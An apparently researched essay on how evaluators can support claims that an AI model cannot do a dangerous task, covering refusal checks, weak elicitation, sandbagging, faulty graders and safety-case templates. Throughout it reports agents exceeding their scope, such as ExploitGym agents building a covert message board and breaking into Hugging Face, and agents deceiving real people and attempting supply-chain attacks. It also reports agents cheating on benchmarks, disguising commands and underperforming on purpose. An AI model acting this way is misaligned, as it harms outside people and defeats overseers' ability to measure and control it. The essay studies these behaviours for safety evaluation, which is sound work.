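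They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to skills, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion would still hold under another plausible theory. They also answer two objections. The first is that benchmarks are working tools for developers, who need quick comparisons more than careful inference. That may be a good reason to leave out the card during product development, but not when a developer uses the score to claim that a model is safe without safeguards. The second, better objection is that predicting real outcomes matters more than identifying skills. A component test that reliably predicted end-to-end success would need less theory behind it. But to show that a test did this, evaluators would first need many results on the whole task, and they usually run component tests because those results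 are hard to get.

### Refusal and harmless twins

A model may fail a dangerous task because it declines to do it. An open refusal is easy to see in the record, but ARC Evals lists less obvious ones, such as doing part of a task and suggesting that somebody else finish it, or wrongly claiming to lack a tool. Evaluators should count the runs in which the model made a serious attempt and report that number beside the score.

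A developer can find out whether a model failed because it refused by testing a version without refusal training. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested several of these "helpful-only" versions along with the ordinary ones and used the scores of whichever version did best in each area. Outside evaluators often have no access to such versions, but they can test the model on a harmless task that needs the same skill.

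An agent that does no harm may be careful, or it may be too incompetent to get as far as the harm. To distinguish the two, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, paired each of 212 risky programming tasks with a twin that keeps the workflow and removes the danger. For example, the risky task might ask for a code change to go through although a required check has failed, while in the twin the check has passed. They ran each task and each twin four times with the same model and harness, the software that gives a model its tools, and scored safety only on tasks whose twin the agent had completed all four times. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own coding tool, completed 92.0% of the twins all four times and caused harm at least once in 20.9% of the matching risky tasks.

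A twin for B could ask the agent to review a machine's settings for its owner and list the accounts that have more permissions than they should. If the agent does this well but declines B, the evaluators can't treat its failure on B as inability. A single genuine success on the twin is enough to put an inability claim in doubt. Feng and colleagues instead excluded a task after one failed twin because they needed evidence of reliable competence.

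If the agent fails the twin, the result is harder to interpret, since models sometimes refuse harmless tasks too. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't distinguish these refusals from inability. The twin may also be easier or harder than the original. If the agent completes the twin but fails B after a serious attempt, B probably requires something that the twin doesn't, and the failure may reflect a real inability.

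### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated tries. When elicitation is weak, the record often shows the agent getting the format of commands wrong, forgetting earlier results or never using the most suitable tool. Low success even on fairly easy tasks is another warning sign. Evaluators can check for this by improving the setup and seeing whether the score rises.

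A model's score can rise a lot with a better setup. On FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers that Anthropic tracks for biological risk, Opus 4.5 scored 54.9% without tools or extended reasoning and 69.2% with extended reasoning and a tool for cropping images. The older Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.3% and 63.7%, so in the better setup it beat Opus 4.5 in the worse one by almost nine points. Claude Opus 4.8 reliably completed 95.3% of Feng and colleagues' twin tasks with a minimal harness and 83.5% with a fuller one called OpenCode.

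*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about ability that omits the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It adds that METR found that results on certain agent tasks differed more between elicitation methods than between model versions. A report of a failure on B should therefore include the prompt, the tools, the harness and the improvements the evaluators tried.

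Extra training is the strongest of the methods. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested them on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, training recovered the ability best. Showing the model worked examples, or writing the beginning of its answer for it, worked moderately well, and adjusting its internal signals did not work. But *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model might do better with strategies no human would use, so training it to do B as a human expert does might hold it to a worse method. Training that rewards any successful result would avoid this but take more resources.

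Elicitation has no clear stopping point, because a success proves that the model has the ability, while another failed attempt to improve its performance proves very little. ARC Evals suggests that a second team try to beat the first team's score, and asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve it dramatically. The second team's attempt is better evidence than the declaration.

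### Too few attempts or too small a budget

If the agent succeeds at B in only 15% of attempts, five runs will all fail 44% of the time, and 20 runs will all fail about 4% of the time. Evaluators can calculate these figures before testing and choose enough runs that they would probably see at least one success at the lowest success rate that worries them.

A budget that is too small is usually easy to spot, because the run stops while the agent is still making progress. In an extreme case, AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved its sixth long hacking task in every attempt only when there was no token limit. Feng and colleagues allowed 15 minutes per user request, then discarded and reran the runs that exceeded the limit. To support a claim of inability, it is better to raise the limit as well, because a rerun under the old limit may also run out of time. Evaluators can try several budgets and compare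 the success rates. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, failures at smaller budgets are weak evidence of inability.

An agent can also misjudge how much of its token budget is left. ARC Evals describes agents that submit an answer without checking it, even with plenty of tokens to spare. Evaluators can often fix this by telling the agent how many tokens remain.

### Deliberate underperformance

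The possibility that takes the most work to check is that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team tried to identify those models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal signals. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it still classified only two correctly.

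After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some honest models improved too, so the method was poor at identifying which models were sandbagging. Evaluators who want to claim that a model can't do B don't need to know whether it was sandbagging. If it can do B after such training, they must drop the claim, whatever the reason for its earlier failures.

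The demonstration has to come from the task in question, because training on other tasks did not restore performance. The result may not extend to other cases, since Taylor and colleagues used one base model, tasks with clear right answers, and artificial sandbagging that may be easier to remove than a strategy the model developed itself. B is an open-ended task, so a single demonstration might not be enough. For current models, reading the records and training on demonstrations is a reasonable check but not a guarantee.

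### Step B after 20 runs

Suppose the evaluators have run the test of B 20 times and the grader has recorded no success. If the runs were independent and the grader correct, a success rate of up to about 14% would still be consistent with this result. They don't yet know whether the grader is correct, so they begin with the cheapest checks:

1. They carry out a known solution several times, and the grader accepts it each time. The task can be passed.
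2. They read all 20 records. The agent refused twice, ran out of tokens four times, and made a serious attempt without success 11 times. In the other three runs it reported that it had the higher permissions.
3. They look at the network's own logs for those three runs, which confirm the reports. The grader checks whether the account supplied at the start has become an administrator. In these runs the agent had obtained the same permissions through a second account.

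B contributes to the goal by providing permission to open the file server, whichever account has it. The evaluators therefore change the grader so that it uses the agent's final access to open a folder reserved for administrators. They run the new grader on saved copies of the 20 final states and count three successes. The change from 0 to 3 can't be due to luck, because the runs are the same. A run that avoided B or left the test network would need separate treatment.

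| Stage | Result | What the evaluators may say |
|---|---|---|
| First count | 0 of 20 | This grader recorded no success by this agent in this setup. |
| Known solution accepted | 0 of 20 | The same, and the task can be passed. |
| Grader repaired | 3 of 20 | The agent can do B in this network. Its success rate here is about 15%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 38%. |

After the repair, the evaluators can no longer use B to argue that the agent can't obtain the document. Even if B is unavoidable, an agent that succeeds at it 15% of the time can keep trying. The agent has now passed all four component tests, but that doesn't show that it can do the whole task. The evaluators don't need to fix the two refusals and the four runs that exhausted the budget before dropping the claim that the agent can't obtain the document. Those runs matter for estimating how reliable the agent is, though, and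 15% is probably an underestimate.

If the repaired grader had still found no success, the evaluators would have had to test a version of the model that does not refuse, or use the twin, and then improve the tools, raise the token limit and train the model on demonstrations of B. They would have run the improved agent again without counting the first 20 runs, which came from a weaker setup. If none of 60 new runs succeeded, they could have said that the best agent they managed to build probably succeeds at B less than 5% of the time in this network. That would have been good evidence against the route through B, but not about the backup copy.

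The old grader may also have misjudged any other model that took the test. If the developer has said that an earlier model could not do B, the evaluators should grade that model's saved runs again.

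## When a model reaches the goal by an unplanned route

An agent that obtains the document without attempting B has neither passed nor failed the test of B, so the evaluators have to decide what its run is evidence for. The problem is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model examined tried to cheat in some runs of AISI's security tests. AISI counts a run as cheating if the agent takes an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat clearly more or less often than weaker ones.

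Cheating and route substitution are different, although one run can involve both. If the evaluators ask for the document and set no other rules, an agent that reads the unprotected backup copy skips B without breaking a rule. An agent that copies a published solution to B may be cheating, but it still goes through B. To find out whether a step is avoidable, evaluators need to know which steps the agent took, not whether it broke a rule.

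### A broken task and a working network

OpenAI's system card for its o1 models, published in September 2024, describes a well-known early case. In one capture-the-flag task, the agent had to exploit a weakness in software on another machine, but a fault in the test infrastructure kept that machine from starting. The agent explored the network, found that the evaluators had accidentally left it access to the system that ran the test machines, and used that access to get the flag. OpenAI presented this as a single example and did not report how often such behaviour occurred. It considered the behaviour benign troubleshooting, but noted that the model had gathered more access when its goal proved impossible and had used that access in an unexpected way.

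The model got this flag without exploiting the software. But the evaluators had accidentally created both the obstacle and the way around it, so the run doesn't show that an intruder could avoid exploiting the software on a real network.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, also from July 2026, describes a route that did not depend on a fault in a test. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a separate copy of its own research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to find their own route to information that a researcher should not be able to read. One model found a chain of five independent steps that led to other users' data, at a cost of less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers found the path "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

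AISI does not report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. The exercise does show that an attacker needed neither permission to read other people's data nor any action by those people. If evaluators had asked the same engineers to list the routes beforehand, the engineers would probably have missed this one. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators might be able to match human attackers' knowledge of the routes, but here the people who ran the system didn't know of one that a model could find cheaply.

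The exercise also shows why evaluators should not add every route a model proposes to the map. Models that only read the source code reported the most problems that they rated high or critical, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. A proposed route can't refute anything until somebody completes it. If the threat model also requires the attacker to stay unnoticed, completing the route isn't enough. AISI's basic alerting system missed the agents entirely, but its more advanced monitoring flagged some of their behaviour.

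### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks requires a working attack on a particular software weakness, and the agent proves success by capturing a flag. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it wanted to measure whether its models could find and exploit the weaknesses themselves, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work.

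The agents found a different way to get the flags. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that agents meant to be isolated from one another had set up a shared message board. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task without attacking anything.

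The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained this way, so they looked for ways to make their flags look legitimate and for information about how the scorer worked. They targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find material about the test there. They got in using login details left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws, and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems.

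The agents showed that they could break in, whatever their motive, and accounts of that motive differ slightly. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already sure that their tasks were impossible. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

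OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Once it was under way, more than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined quickly. Whether agents took this route depended heavily on the task. The 198 tasks (22% of the 898) that no model has ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

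The flag could be obtained without exploiting the assigned weakness, but that result is specific to the test because real targets don't generate flags. The break-in shows that a group of agents could get out of a closed test environment and into a real company's systems without anyone directing them. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. In the document example, the agent works alone, and a claim that depends on that condition would not apply to hundreds of copies that had found a way to cooperate.

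### Two cases at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what its security staff found after they noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. AISI had run seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all. The planned route was to attack the simulated networks and retrieve a flag, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35.

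In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. Agents also messaged real people to persuade them to run malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The attempts showed that the agents would try another route and could do some of the steps it required, such as deceiving people under false identities, but because the attempts failed, they did not show that any step on the planned route was avoidable. AISI thinks that several of them failed only because people were vigilant, so these routes might have worked against somebody less careful. They belong on the map as suspected routes, for evaluators to test safely.

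Mythos 5 left the permitted scope in about 21% of its runs, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. Another agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them. The runs were therefore not independent, and one unusual run may have led to others.

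AISI said in its report that it intended to work with METR on an independent review and that the two were still deciding its scope. Anthropic planned an assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts. On 23 October, AISI published its own study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, but its posts up to late October include no review by METR.

On 28 September, AISI reported testing for similar behaviour in simulations, where no outsider could be harmed. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on.

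A higher rate of attacks doesn't by itself show that a model can reach the goal without attacking the systems in scope. To show that, an attack on other systems would have to reach the goal, and the simulated targets would have to resemble real ones, including people like the maintainer who refused.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by Socket, which sells software security, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI concluded that Astra is less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. Both sets of results could be right, since the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI acknowledged in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures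 does not establish reliability across settings.

### How much the test conditions explain

The programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison was surprised mainly that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled filters attacked real targets.

Much evidence supports this view. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed the instruction. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. At Hugging Face, too, most of the trouble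 came from tasks that nobody had solved.

The agents may also have misunderstood where they were. Anthropic found four other incidents in which evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake. An agent in that position could reasonably treat a real company as part of the exercise. AISI doesn't yet know when its own agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

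These conditions do not explain every case. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went outside its scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and that they joined because they wanted to help the other agents.

The sceptical reading mainly concerns how often a model will behave this way, and it is a good reason not to assume the same rates in ordinary use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the tools and instructions it gives its released products. That result matters to a customer who wants to know whether a released model will attack strangers.

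An inability claim is about what a model can't do without safeguards, so switching off the filters is the right way to test it. Open internet access is usually right too, because real attackers have it. An impossible task may make the agent look harder for another route, but that route will work on a real target only if it exists there. The sceptical reading weakens a refutation of the inability claim only if the test itself supplied the route or some of the help, as in the o1 case.

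### Questions to ask about the run

Before judging a run, evaluators need to know what the agent did, and they can't rely on asking it. In AISI's study of cheating, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The record of the run can be unreliable too. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, so the two findings may concern different logs. The safest source is a log the agent can't access, such as one kept by the network.

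Evaluators can then ask whether the route would exist outside the test. A route through the grader, the stored answers or the machines hosting the test would not. AISI's five-step path would exist outside it, since AISI says its findings applied equally to the platform its researchers use. Faults inside a simulated network are harder to classify. The people who built AISI's December range misconfigured a router by mistake, but administrators of real networks also misconfigure routers. Evaluators need evidence about how common the fault is in real networks to decide whether such a route counts.

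They should also compare the help the agent used with the help the threat model allows. In AISI's cloud exercise, the agent started with a researcher's access, so the route counts against claims about insiders or intruders with stolen accounts, but not claims about outsiders. The Hugging Face agents used exposed login details that anyone could have found. They also had the package server OpenAI provided, hundreds of other agents to work with, and in some cases far larger token budgets than OpenAI's customers get. An amateur would have little of this, but a well-funded group that had stolen the model might have most of it.

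Finally, evaluators should ask whether the run shows a dangerous ability other than the one they were testing. OpenAI's experience shows what can happen if they don't. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. By 5 July, agents had taken control of that server. OpenAI closed the known holes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents began using the server as a message board again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. Although the early runs were useless as ExploitGym scores, they were the best available warning that the agents could get out.

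| Case | Would the route exist outside the test? | Would a real actor have the help? | Does it show another dangerous ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's broken task | No | No | Slightly. The agent found and used access that nobody meant to give it. |
| AISI's cloud exercise | Yes | Yes, with a researcher's account | No. This was the ability under test. |
| Producing ExploitGym's flags | No | No | Yes, getting round a scorer |
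| The Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Partly | Yes, a coordinated attack on a real company |
| AISI's July incident | Possibly, but the attempts failed | Yes | Yes, deceiving real people |
| AISI's Astra simulation | It depends on how realistic the targets were | Probably | Yes, supply-chain attacks |

### Three scores for one model

Some cheating runs are harder to set aside because they are mixed in with the runs that produce the score. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR uses more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some runs, Sol extracted information about hidden tests or the expected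 answer.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, by the first count. By the last count, Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

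For example, suppose an agent attempts one long task 20 times, solving it honestly in 6 runs, failing honestly in 6 and cheating successfully in 8. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, 50% if they drop them, and 70% if they count them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so this task is beyond the agent's horizon under the first method, exactly at it under the second, and within it under the third. A few long tasks like this can change the measured horizon substantially.

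Each count makes a different assumption about how the agent would have done in the eight runs if it couldn't cheat. Counting them as failures assumes it would have failed every time, and dropping them assumes it would have succeeded at the same rate as in the other 12 runs. Counting them as successes assumes either that it would have succeeded every time or that cheating is as good as solving the task. The success rate without cheating is between 30% and 70%, and the 20 runs can't narrow it further.

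Dropping the runs in which agents cheated probably overstates ability if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. Unsolved ExploitGym tasks were concentrated on the message board, which suggests that they do, at least in that test. Dropping the runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval for that count is so wide. Counting the runs as failures understates ability if the agent cheats because cheating is quicker.

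A programmer at work usually has no hidden answer to extract, so most of these shortcuts would not exist outside the test. The 270 hours is therefore not a reasonable estimate of how much software work Sol can do. The 11.3 hours is a cautiously low estimate, but a claim that Sol lacks an ability needs an upper limit. Even by that count the interval reaches 40 hours, and it would be wider if it allowed for the chance that some of the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly. If a developer's danger threshold were 30 hours, none of the three counts would show that Sol was below it.

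METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgment may well be right, but it relies more on the developer's own evidence. METR could get a better measurement by closing the loopholes and repeating the affected tasks. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

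### Counting the run twice

Now suppose that the evaluators give an agent the whole document task 20 times, and that they believe B is unavoidable. They read the network's logs and sort the runs by what happened:

| Runs | What the agent did | Score on B | Claim that B is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Made a serious attempt at B, did not succeed, and never got the document | Failure | Still possible |
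| 2 | Found a copy of the document in the grader's files, without trying B | Void | Still possible, since a real company has no grader |
| 2 | Read the unprotected backup copy, without trying B | Void | False |

If the evaluators counted all 20 runs as failures at B, they could say that the agent's success rate at B is probably below 14%. But the agent attempted B only 16 times, so the correct limit is about 17%. Counting void runs as failures makes the agent look less able than the evidence shows, and the error grows with the number of void runs. If the agent had seriously attempted B before giving up and reading the backup, that attempt would still count as a failure at B.

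The two backup runs provide no score on B, but either one is enough to refute the claim that B is unavoidable, provided that real networks have backups like this one. Either run also shows that the agent can obtain the document, so the evaluators have to drop the claim that it can't, even if the agent never succeeds at B.

The evaluators should remove the document from the grader's files and repeat those two runs, because that route exists only in the test. They may also remove the backup copy to measure B cleanly, but the test network would then lack a known route, so the backup has to stay on their map. If they treat the backup route as a bug, fix it, and report only the clean runs, they will hide the one result that answered their original question.

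## Writing a claim of inability that the results support

Once the evaluators have checked the failures and dealt with the unplanned routes, somebody has to state what the model can't do. Decision-makers will often read only that statement. Goemans and colleagues give one of the most detailed guides to supporting it, a template for arguing that a model's limited abilities keep the risk of cyberattacks acceptable.

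### From an objective to a test result

The template starts from the objective that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state this objective in words because they don't think anyone can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI. They leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable, given the model's benefits.

The developer then lists the risk models, or threat models. Attackers come in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. In the worked example, the non-expert attacking critical national infrastructure might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The safety argument fails if the model lets this person work as well as an apprentice one tier up, who has one to three years of cybersecurity experience.

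Next, the developer turns the risk model into component tests. In the example, these are two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set has a pass mark, ideally based on experiments measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues warn that volunteers may not have a real attacker's motivation, and that developers have an incentive to choose tasks their model does badly on. They suggest that outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

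Finally, the developer runs the tests with the model working alone, with a person giving it hints, or with volunteers using it. Automated runs matter even when the threat is a person, because a skilled attacker could build an agent around the model that performs better than the attacker would by chatting with it. The developer must also show that the elicitation was good enough for the attacker in question. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, but elicitation should match the best known methods if the attacker is a state, which may still have private training data that the evaluators lack.

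Goemans and colleagues count the two task sets as adequate if failing either one means that the risk model is of no concern. This treats finding flaws and exploiting them as steps an attacker can't skip. But attackers often skip the first by using flaws that somebody else has published and the target hasn't yet fixed. A developer who follows the template should either require the model to fail both sets or explain why an attacker on these targets needs to find a new flaw.

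### Starting with the easiest attacks

No developer can test every combination of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If the AI model can't help with those, they argue, "it is unlikely that there is another area of high concern".

This works if abilities come in a fixed order, so that anyone who can do a harder task can also do all the easier ones. Social scientists call such a set of tasks a Guttman scale. Human skills in a trade come fairly close to one, because people usually learn the basics first. For example, someone who can find unknown flaws in a web browser can almost certainly run someone else's attack program.

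AI models don't learn skills in the order people do. In their paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, Barnett and Thiergart point out that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss. The models in OpenAI's gpt-oss comparison all scored above people on a virology troubleshooting test and below them on a test about faulty laboratory protocols, although people had scored about the same on both. In AISI's cloud exercise, a model found a path that a routine review would probably have missed.

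Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's models reached the company's threshold for help with known weapons before its threshold for novel ones, which is the order we would expect from how hard each is for humans. But this is a single comparison between two broad abilities, and the template relies on the order holding across many attackers and methods.

A developer can check the order of difficulty on earlier models. Suppose 20 of them failed the easiest scenario, and the developer tests all 20 on the harder ones. A single success shows that a model can fail the easiest scenario and still succeed at a harder one. If none succeed, exceptions could still occur in up to about 14% of such models, and the real uncertainty is larger because models from the same family tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

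Easiest-first testing also misses volume. The template measures help by whether the attacker moves up a tier. A model that lets an amateur run a thousand amateur attacks at once moves nobody up a tier, but it could do a lot of damage. Goemans and colleagues list this among their questions for further research. Difficulty for people is a reasonable guide to which scenario to test first, but not a good enough reason to skip the others. A developer with little time could at least run one test for each distinct kind of skill.

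### Attacks that nobody has seen yet

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Conventional attacks use well-understood techniques that defenders already observe, so evaluators can list and test them. Novel attacks would use AI in ways nobody yet knows, so evaluators cannot write tests for them. Instead, the developer promises to monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the system offline quickly in an emergency.

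Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for this part, meaning reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. The first is that harm could happen faster than anyone can notice and respond, especially if the model's weights are public, because nobody can recall such a model. The second is that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down. The paper leaves it to whoever writes a full safety case to answer these defeaters.

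The Hugging Face incident illustrates both problems, because OpenAI let the run continue after an early warning, though this happened during testing rather than after a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This shows that a developer will sometimes make a large sacrifice for safety. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on would be harder, so the objection about incentives still has force.

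Goemans and colleagues' definitions leave a gap between conventional and novel attacks, although they treat the two as opposites that together cover every attack. A technique that a few specialists understand but nobody has seen in use is neither conventional, because defenders don't observe it, nor novel, because somebody knows it. Some of these techniques are secret for national security reasons, which the paper lists as a separate difficulty. The simplest fix is to define the second group as every attack the developer didn't test, which closes the gap and makes clear how much the monitoring has to cover.

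The larger problem with the wording is that an inability claim is supposed to hold without safeguards, and monitoring and emergency shutdown are safeguards. A developer who completes the template has therefore made an inability claim about known attacks and a control claim about all other attacks, and the summary should make that clear.

Some developers have begun to test for novelty directly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, which asks a model to invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately, because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is "hard to anticipate". A low score would be some evidence that a model won't come up with new routes to an attack by itself. But inventing a prediction method is different from inventing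 an attack, so the test can't replace monitoring.

### Whether failures can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart reject the idea that testing can establish a model's inability. They argue that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but a failure sets no upper limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type on a security benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

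They add a concern that applies especially to component tests. A model that narrowly fails every step may look safe but could pick up the missing skill during a long task, for example by reading documentation or learning from its own mistakes. Ten failures in short tests of B are then a poor guide to whether the model would still fail at B on the fifth day of an intrusion.

The Frontier Model Forum takes the opposite position, and its bottleneck assessments count a missing ability as evidence of low risk. In its example, if a novice using the model performs far below expert level on the key technical tasks, the developer can treat the bottleneck as still in place. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only as ability approaches expert level.

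The two sides are partly talking about different claims. "The model can't do B" covers every future prompt, tool and training method, and no amount of testing can support it. "An amateur with today's tools can't get the model to do B" is much narrower. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators who are better than the attackers at drawing out abilities could in principle support a claim like this. In 2024, however, they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would miss abilities or important routes.

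The GPT-4 Turbo example also counts against a careless version of the narrower claim, because better supporting software alone raised the score, and an attacker could have written that software. A safety margin of ten points above the first score would have been too small to help. The Forum is right to allow for better techniques and to put a time limit on results, but the allowance should reflect jumps of this size, at least until the evaluators have tried hard to produce one themselves.

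Newer results show what a more cautious estimate looks like. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model it released in October 2026, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports their scores on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
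| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score, counting refusals as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |

Since the weights are identical, refusals probably explain most of the 15-point difference. When OpenAI counted every refusal by GPT-Rosalind-6 as a correct answer, the score was 85.0%. That is above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability, while both ordinary scores were below it. A developer who wants an upper limit can also count other doubtful failures as correct, such as attempts that ran out of budget. The adjustment can't correct for a weakness in elicitation that nobody has noticed.

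The narrow claim also depends on the security of the model's weights. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers because they can test a version that doesn't refuse, or train the model for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart note that this advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the weights. A claim that relies on this advantage therefore needs a supporting claim that the weights are safe from the attackers it covers.

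### What developers still claim

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in February 2025 that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research expected "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Models were already nearing expert scores on benchmarks. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about faulty laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access.

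For some abilities Shlegeris was right, and early. Three months later Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. But developers didn't give up inability arguments. They began making them about more demanding abilities, such as designing novel weapons instead of making known ones. Anthropic's system cards from 2026 contain several:

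| Model | What the model can't do, according to Anthropic | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Reach the threshold for automated AI research | It did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Reach the threshold for automated AI research | It is comparable to Mythos 5 and not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers. |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Replace rare expert talent in developing novel weapons (CB-2) | Experts found weaknesses in its judgement and ideas. |
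| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | The same | It differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of its weaknesses. |

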